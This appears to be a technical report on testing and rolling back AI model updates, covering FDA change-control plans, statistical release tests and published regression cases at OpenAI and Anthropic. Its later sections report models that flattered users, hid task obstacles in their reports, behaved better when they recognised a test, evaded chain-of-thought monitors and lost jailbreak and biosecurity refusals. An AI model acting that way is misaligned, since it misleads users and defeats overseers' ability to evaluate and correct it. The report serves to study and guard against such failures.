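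The shop should decide what will trigger a rollback before the release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. For example, it might restore the September version automatically if the sequential score reaches 20 or if the assistant reveals one customer's address to another. It could leave ambiguous signs, such as a rise in complaints, to a named person with the authority to act. Practising the rollback beforehand would show whether it takes an hour or a day.

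A rollback prevents further harm from the update but doesn't undo the harm already done. The shop still has to find the customers who received false promises or wrongful refusals and put those cases right. The rollback also removes any improvements the update made, including any security fixes released with it.

### Predetermined change control plans

Medical regulators have formalised some of these practices. In the United States, a medical device maker generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for specified future changes when it first submits the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress authorised it in 2022.

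FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The protocol should compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. If an update fails its criteria and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA can take legal action against a maker that departs from an authorised plan.

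One hypothetical example in the guidance is a hospital monitor that warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The monitor's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin. If the retrained model can also predict instability in advance, the maker can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan didn't cover it.

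The guidance asks makers to describe how they will monitor devices after an update. It is less firm about rollback, asking only whether, "if applicable", there will be criteria or a plan for returning to a previous version.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only chest scans, and the second also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

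The versions disagreed on only ten patients. The published percentages imply that the update corrected eight diagnoses and introduced two errors. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two versions disagree. But the paper appears to have tested whether the versions labelled the same number of patients as having the disease (both labelled 63), rather than whether they were equally accurate.

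The plan required the update to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old version at detecting the disease or at ruling it out. The update passed easily. Its measured detection rate was 44.6%, compared with 41.0% for the old version, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. Testing the two versions on separate groups of patients would have made that interval about three times as wide. The margin was generous, though, since it could have allowed the detection rate to fall to almost 31%. The researchers had also used the same 300 patients to validate the first version, although they trained the update on other people.

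Fibresolve keeps using the old model for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300. The old version therefore still works if the maker needs to restore it for everyone.

Few makers have used these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Use may be growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, including 22 that the FDA cleared in 2025. These counts are approximate because the FDA's database and the device's own public summary did not match for nine of the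 34.

The radiology review also found that the public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or specify what decline in performance would trigger retraining. The full plans are confidential and may contain these details, but hospitals can't check. Monitoring matters because, as *AEGIS* points out, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance. Neither study of the plans measured whether devices with such plans had fewer regressions.

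The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025, and other regulators are moving in the same direction. An international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The European Union may add them to its device rules, though *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* cautions that they would cover only changes a maker can foresee when it applies. This is a particular problem for generative AI, where an update can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) sought public comment on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

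## Keeping many updates in a row from adding up to a loss

The SPI criterion covers a single update. Suppose the shop sets ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 and retrains every month, using the version in service as the baseline each time. Twelve updates that each lose one percentage point would all stay within the margin but together lower the success rate from 70% to 58%. The risk of error also grows. If each month's test independently has a 5% chance of passing a candidate that breaks the limit, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

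The full twelve-point loss is unlikely, because a candidate exactly one point worse passes such a test only 5% of the time. Smaller losses are more dangerous because, with plenty of test data, a candidate half a point worse passes almost every time. Twelve such updates would add up to a six-point loss even if every test result were correct.

### Choosing what to compare with

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep when it happens over a series of drug trials in which each new drug can be slightly worse than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could lose up to five points on one measure if it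 improved the other.

In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated with each update, so every pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In a third, every proposal was four points better than the version in use. The table shows the sensitivity under five approval rules.

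| Each update must pass against | Worsening proposals, at the end | Mixed proposals, at the end | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| All earlier versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| All earlier versions, with credit for proven gains | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

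Comparing only with the latest version let sensitivity fall by seven points in about nine updates. Comparing only with the original prevented that but let the software lose much of what it had gained from the mixed proposals. Even if the shop used both comparisons, as the FDA's guidance on change control plans recommends, a success rate that had climbed from 70% to 80% could slide by one point a month back to 69% without failing either. Requiring each candidate to come within the margin of every earlier version prevents such a slide.

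Without credit for proven gains, the rule that compares with all earlier versions also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a moving window of 15 rounds. With credit, the limit rose by another 0.2 for each proven gain expected in that window. Both rules delayed good updates, so their average was lower when every proposal was a large improvement. The shop would also have to keep its old versions working, and September's logs may overlap poorly with a version from a year ago.

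Another remedy is to require proof of a gain from time to time. Under the last rule in the table, a company regains some of its permitted errors whenever it proves that an update is better than the previous benchmark. The shop could instead require its assistant to beat the version from six months earlier, with no margin. Proving a gain takes more data than showing that a loss is small, but small gains add up to a larger one that is easier to detect. Six half-point improvements make three points, which the shop could detect with about a thirty-sixth of the data needed for a half-point gain, if the noise per case is the same. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

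### Dividing the error rate

To keep the chance of any mistake in a year below 5%, the shop can give each of its twelve tests an error rate of 0.05/12 ≈ 0.4%. The lower bound is then about 2.64 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.645, and the shop needs about twice as much data to keep an 80% chance of passing a given improvement.

If the series has no fixed end, the shop can give test number k an error rate of δ/[k(k + 1)]. These rates are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds δ. By the twelfth test, the bound is 3.4 standard errors below the estimate, and the shop needs about three times as much data as for a single test at 5%.

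*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach for systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful, and the paper's version replaces the proof with a statistical test. Suppose a candidate wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version and loses 45%. With at most 512 comparisons, it has a 28.7% chance of passing the test at the full 5% error rate, but only a 4.6% chance at the share of that rate given to the tenth test. No test could pass it more than 14.6% of the time at that share.

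They also simulated 2,000 series of 40 updates to the settings of a numerical program. In 76.5% of the series, a quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one update that brought no improvement. Adding a confirmation test with a divided error rate prevented all such mistakes and slightly improved the final result, but it took 8.9 times as many evaluations. A confirmation test with a constant 5% error rate also prevented them all and needed slightly fewer evaluations.

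In other simulations, dividing the error rate lowered the share of series with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were updates that made no difference, and it also blocked some useful updates. The shop may therefore do better with a constant error rate if it can roll back easily.

### How a test set wears out

These calculations assume that each test uses fresh data. Suppose instead that the shop tests every candidate on the same 1,000 cases, and its engineers read the results, fix what failed and try again. After several rounds, the candidate is partly tailored to those cases, so it scores better on them than it will with other customers.

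Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 random features and random yes-or-no labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They then kept the features that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and a separate test set of 10,000 examples. About 500 features pass both checks by luck, each with a correlation of only about 0.015 with the label. A classifier that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on the same test set.

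One remedy is to let engineers use the test set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's training score with its test score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

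Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, but with a threshold of four points its answers could be off by about that much, which is too imprecise to detect a one-point loss. The proven guarantee also requires far more data than the experiment used. By the paper's formula, answering 100 questions to within two points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, takes about 350 million test cases. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use.

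In practice, test sets have lost much less reliability through reuse than this theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, though reuse may have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar finding for Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, where public rankings predicted rankings on hidden data well. One explanation, proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models tend to get the same cases right, so testing many of them reveals less about the test set than testing many unrelated models would.

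Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Choosing the best of 30 training settings on the test set, instead of on separate data, inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a large image benchmark and by up to 2.8 points on small language tasks. The rankings barely changed when every model had this advantage, but 18 of 40 models changed rank when only one model in a comparison had it.

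The shop's release test resembles the unequal comparison if engineers have used the test results to adjust the candidate but not the baseline. If that inflated the candidate's score by one point, it would cancel the 0.01 margin. Engineers may wear out the test more than Fregonara and colleagues measured, because engineers can use earlier results to choose what to try next, and the random search in that study did not.

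The simplest protection is to test each candidate on new conversations that the engineers haven't seen, then move those conversations into the development set. The shop has plenty of conversations, but having people grade 1,000 new ones every month is expensive. It could save the new ones for the final decision and use the old ones for everyday checks.

### How a policy shapes its own logs

Fresh logs have a different weakness. They only show the actions the deployed policy took. Suppose the October assistant gives a partial refund to everyone who reports a damaged item. October's logs will then contain no vouchers. If the shop trains on each month's logs with SPIBB, the algorithm will have too few examples of vouchers, so it will copy the baseline's probability of offering one, which is now zero. The assistant will never offer a voucher again, even if customers come to prefer them.

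Stock control has a similar problem. When a product sells out, sales can understate demand. A policy that orders too little therefore makes demand look low, which can lead the next policy to order even less. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordering policies, treated sales on days with signs of a stockout as the minimum demand and estimated the real demand.

The shop can keep learning about vouchers by always offering them to a small share of customers. If a voucher brings £0.50 in profit, each one costs the shop £0.90 compared with the £1.40 from a partial refund in the earlier example. With 463 complaints a month, a 5% share would produce the 20 examples that SPIBB needs within a month, while a 1% share would take more than four months. The 20 examples cost about £18 in either case. As in the returns example, a larger share also makes off-policy evaluation more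 precise.

But once the shop has learned enough, the random vouchers keep costing money and giving some customers a worse reply. The shop could then lower the share of random vouchers, and raise it again if conditions seem to have changed. It should vary only replies that are acceptable in themselves, so it should never try a false delivery promise.

### When conditions change

Old logs can also mislead because customers and products change. Suppose we estimate from the logs that a candidate would have solved 74% of cases in June, 72% in July, 70% in August and 68% in September, while the baseline would have solved 70% every month. The candidate's average of 71% is higher than the baseline's, but if the trend continues, the candidate will solve only 66% in October.

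Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore test a forecast of performance instead of a past average. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) had already used such forecasts to choose policies, but without a safety guarantee. The safe method, SPIN, has four steps:

1. Use importance sampling to estimate how each policy would have performed in each past episode.
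2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it into the future.
3. Measure the forecast's uncertainty by randomly reversing the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve, refitting it and repeating this many times.
4. Release the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's.

The researchers tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system whose users' interests changed with the seasons, with a target error rate of 5%. A similar method that assumed no change broke the safety limit in 19.8% of cases when interests changed slowly and 11.9% when they changed fastest. The rate was lower with faster change because the method's estimates were noisier, so it kept the baseline more often. SPIN's error rate was between 4.7% and 6.6%, and it also improved performance more than the other method. When interests didn't change, neither method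 broke the limit, but SPIN improved performance less.

SPIN's guarantee assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend that the chosen type of curve can represent. A courier strike would break this assumption by causing a sudden jump. The guarantee also assumes that the policy's own past actions don't cause the change. If generous refunds attract more claims, for instance, this assumption fails because the trend partly depends on which policy the shop used. Even under these assumptions, Chandak and colleagues prove only that the intervals become accurate as the number of past episodes grows without limit. They also reused test data across updates and found that the resulting error could be negligible compared with the error from ignoring change.

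Changing conditions also weaken the comparison with earlier versions. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the versions' relative performance kept changing, so a candidate could look better during the test and be worse later. The rule that compared each update with all earlier versions averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

An update can change the conditions under which it is judged. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes changes to its own settings. Its release test gives each successive change a smaller share of a single error budget and widens the confidence bound according to how much the change shifts the data. Wu and colleagues point out that the combined system has not been proved safe.

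### Screening machine-written inventory policies

InvEvolve combines several of these remedies. In each period, a language model writes new stock-ordering rules as code, and the system calculates what each rule would have cost on past demand. Replaying past data works better here than for the shop's conversations, because ordering more stock usually doesn't change how much customers want.

The lower confidence bound on a new rule's savings must be high enough compared with both a standard rule that a manager has chosen as the reference and the best rule found so far. Both comparisons include an allowance, ξ, for the difference between past and future demand. Comparing each new rule with the reference prevents performance from gradually declining, as long as the manager doesn't keep replacing the reference with a worse one.

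The proof adds up the error rates across periods, so keeping the chance of error over a year to 5% again requires a monthly rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, with 125 comparisons a month and 100 past demand records, the standard formula subtracts 47% of the largest possible cost difference from each estimated saving. The experiments adjusted this amount when the history was short. The proof also assumes that ξ is large enough, but the system can only estimate ξ from earlier changes in demand.

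Huang and colleagues tested InvEvolve on 30 sets of retail records, each with a year of history and a 30-day test. It beat the best of five standard ordering rules on 20 sets, where its costs were 9.2% lower on average. Each set had only one test period, so the results don't show whether the screening would prevent a gradual decline over many updates.

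## Regressions that passed the checks in deployed AI assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published accounts of changes that passed their checks and then made their assistants worse. In most cases, users noticed the problem before the company understood it. In the most recent case, OpenAI found a regression before release and shipped the model with extra instructions to reduce it.

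### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI builds an update to a ChatGPT model by testing many small changes separately, combining them and evaluating the result. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o included fresher data, changes to the model's use of feedback and memory, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said on 2 May that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

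For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.2. The honest reply still leads by 0.3 with any one change and by 0.1 with any two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.1. The honest reply would therefore still come out ahead in tests of the changes one at a time or in pairs.

The combined model's results on OpenAI's stored test sets were generally good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its rules for model behaviour discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease.

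The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it had just begun using as a reward signal in training. A model that has learned to win approval clicks through flattery will also do well in a test that counts them, however many people take part. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An A/B test that lasts a few days has the same weakness.

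The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flattering version for up to five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users. A test that scored flattery in the combined model could have prevented the release, but only if OpenAI had been willing to hold back an update that users liked.

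### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Claude's answers can get worse without any retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a decline in the summer of 2025 to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. Misrouting was much rarer for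 customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

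The third began with an attempt to fix an older problem. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one of the likelier tokens at random. Claude runs across several chips, so the software has to compare probabilities calculated in different places. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so the likeliest token could differ between steps, and it sometimes dropped out. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different fault. A shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

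Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small canary group first. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the problematic conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to traffic routing.

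Averaging over all traffic makes such a fault hard to see. Suppose correctly routed requests succeed 60% of the time and misrouted ones 40%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 points, and detecting that reliably would take more than a million graded requests before and after the change. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take about 75 requests from each. If the actual loss per request was close to that large, regularly running the same test prompts on every group of live servers could have revealed the misrouting weeks earlier. A program that looks for unexpected alphabets would have been enough to catch the stray Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added one to its deployment process.

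### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, users of Claude Code again complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline with no clear pattern.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people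 kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. A more precise accuracy test would not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic had misjudged how much loss its users would tolerate. A trial with a small share of users might have revealed this.

The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to an old session. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each decision. From 26 March, Anthropic intended to clear the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, a bug cleared it at every message after that, keeping only the most recent block. Claude continued working but progressively lost track of the reasons for its actions. It became forgetful and repetitive, and it chose tools oddly. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why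 some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One of them changed how reasoning was displayed, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. To catch the fault, a test would have had to use the version that customers had, leave a session idle, resume it and continue for several messages.

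The third change was a system prompt instruction meant to make Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's new model, write less. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

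One bad result among many evaluations could be a fluke, but a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. A drop of this size is easy to miss, since detecting a three-point fall took thousands of cases per version in the shop's example. Anthropic says the line was harmful in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem.

### GPT-6.2, November 2026

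OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main findings of the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an agent might finish a task without a file it needed and not tell the user that it couldn't find the file.

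Unlike sycophancy in April 2025, this behaviour already had a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October update, has a section on the same problem, which it calls "Blocker Deception". OpenAI could therefore measure the regression before any customer encountered it. It released the models with added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these instructions substantially reduce the omissions.

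The remedy works only when the instructions are present, so a developer who builds a different agent on the same model would have to write and test similar ones. The size of the original decline also matters. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline from The New Stack that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline doesn't name the comparison model. Doubling a 1% rate would be much less serious than doubling a 20% rate.

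Tests before release caught other regressions in GPT-6.2. OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and adjusted how the models respond to high-risk requests. Mowshowitz calls this adjustment a partial remedy.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another fault, which outside testers found by asking for help in evading screening for dangerous biological materials. Versions with OpenAI's full safeguards refused every time. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around an early version, the model itself rarely refused, although earlier models tested the same way had refused. If SecureBio had tested only the complete product, it would have missed the loss of the model's own refusals, one of two layers of protection. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October,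 and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test. That result is encouraging, but refusals on new requests would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI by then knew which task the model had failed.

OpenAI has released models with known regressions. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI reports that one version did worse than its GPT-5.1 predecessor on a jailbreak test. Faulty grading explained some of the difference, and OpenAI left the rest for future updates. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended during coding tasks. Such a release can be reasonable if the model is much better in other ways, but it satisfies a guard-rail only if the regression is within the margin the company set for that behaviour beforehand.

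### When a model recognises a test

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being evaluated. Such signs can appear in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model's work.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a harmful update can look like an improvement. Suppose the old version hides an obstacle in 2% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 10% of all other tasks. It recognises 80% of the tests, so its measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The new version also hides obstacles in 2% of recognised tests, but in 14% of other tasks, and it recognises 95% of the tests. Its measured rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 14% = 2.6%. The measured rate therefore falls, while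 the rate in real use rises from 10% to 14%.

More data would not correct the error, just as it would not correct the error from a hidden cause in off-policy evaluation. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a related caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Testers can check for a difference by running the same tasks with and without the clues that give a test away, such as placeholder names or implausibly tidy files, and comparing the results. Counting mentions of testing in the chain of thought is less reliable. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without putting it into words.

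Companies also use software to check a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitors. OpenAI said that similar results for GPT-6 Astra came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitor. Those results are therefore stronger evidence of the model's ability to evade monitors than of its tendency to do so.

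Evidence from real work avoids much of this difficulty. If the shop ran the assistant in shadow mode on live messages, the assistant would have few clues that it was being tested, although an agent might notice that its actions had no effect. After release, the shop could compare the assistant's reports with the order records for a random sample of finished cases. This would reveal unreported obstacles even if the assistant had not mentioned them in its reasoning.

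### Comparing the causes

The table covers the seven faults that reached users undetected or misjudged, and the omissions in GPT-6.2 that OpenAI knew about. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training.

| Fault | Time in use | Main causes | Would more of the same testing have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Up to 5 days | Unmeasured behaviour, misleading user signal, interaction of changes | No |
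| Misrouted requests | 30 days to the first fix | Change outside the weights, small share of traffic | Only with a very large sample |
| Nonsense tokens | 8 days | Change outside the weights, rare errors | Possibly |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 9 to 18 days | Change outside the weights, rare conditions | Only under the failing conditions |
| Lower default effort | 34 days | Change outside the weights, misjudged margin | No |
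| Lost reasoning | 15 days | Change outside the weights, rare state | No |
| Length limit | 4 days | Change outside the weights, interaction of changes, narrow tests | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2's omissions | Known at release | Accepted regression | Existing tests caught it |

Six of the seven faults that passed the checks involved no retraining. A KL penalty or a limit on training steps could not have prevented them, and a company that runs its full release test only on new models would not have run it for any of these six. But the policy customers use also includes the prompt, the settings and the software that picks each token, so changing any of these creates a new policy.

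Such changes can have large effects. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A company that changed both the model and the harness between two tests could easily credit the wrong one for a gain, or miss a decline in the model.

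A larger sample would clearly have helped with only one or two of the faults. Most of the others involved behaviour or situations that the tests had left out. The shop might test its assistant on 100,000 single messages and learn nothing about what happens when a customer returns to a conversation after an hour. Once someone has thought of a neglected situation, adding a few tests for it is often the simplest remedy.

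Faults that affected all users at once also tended to be noticed sooner. OpenAI began to undo the GPT-4o update within four days, while the misrouting affected under 1% of requests for more than three weeks before a second change made it obvious. This is a problem for staged releases, because a fault that affects few requests can last for a long time.

### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try an update first. By October 2026, its safety reports included tests for deception of users and tests on mental-health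 conversations and cases that users had flagged.

The GPT-6.2 results suggest that this wider testing can detect behavioural faults before release. They are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would stop a release. Deception was on its 2025 list of concerns that could block a launch, and the company released the models after reducing the problem but not eliminating it. That doesn't break its promise, which was to consider such faults when approving a launch.

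Anthropic responded to the 2025 faults by replacing the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. When users complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out a fault in the systems that run the models, possibly because of that work. But its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described. The company began investigating in early March and removed the last of the three faults on 20 April.

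Anthropic then announced that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and test the effect of each line. It had already found the 3% drop this way, which is some reason to expect the procedure to work. Anthropic also plans gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make Claude less intelligent. More of its staff will use the same version as the public.

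Anthropic also tried its automated code reviewer on the change that had caused Claude to lose its reasoning. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is useful, but it covers only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about. A reviewer that flagged most changes would also have caught this bug, and engineers would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

### Limits of the public record

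Nobody can calculate from these cases how often a regression gets past the checks, because companies choose which faults to describe. They rarely publish the ones they catch, so SecureBio's report is unusual. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it doesn't say how many candidates it rejected. A company that publishes detailed accounts of its failures may have worse checks than its competitors, or it may be more open.

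Early accounts can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, described two faults on 9 September and said that both were resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second had also affected another model, Opus 3, and the full account on 17 September described three faults. The 30% figure in that account measures how many Claude Code users had a message misrouted, and some of them may still have received good answers.

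Published test scores can also change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copy and 2% about three hours later, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it made the corrections to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. The new model hallucinated about a third as often as the old one according to the first copy, and about a fifth as often according to the later one. Both copies show an improvement, but a reader who compared the old model's rate from one with the new model's rate from the other would misjudge its size.

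User complaints can reveal faults that no test covers, as they did with GPT-4o and Claude Code, but they don't establish a decline by themselves. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes harsh early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. Eight minutes after its release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable, and the business professor Ethan Mollick found it very unstable. But the model ranked second on a broad index of independent tests. The early testers may have found real faults that the index doesn't measure, or they may have tried tasks on which the model is weak.

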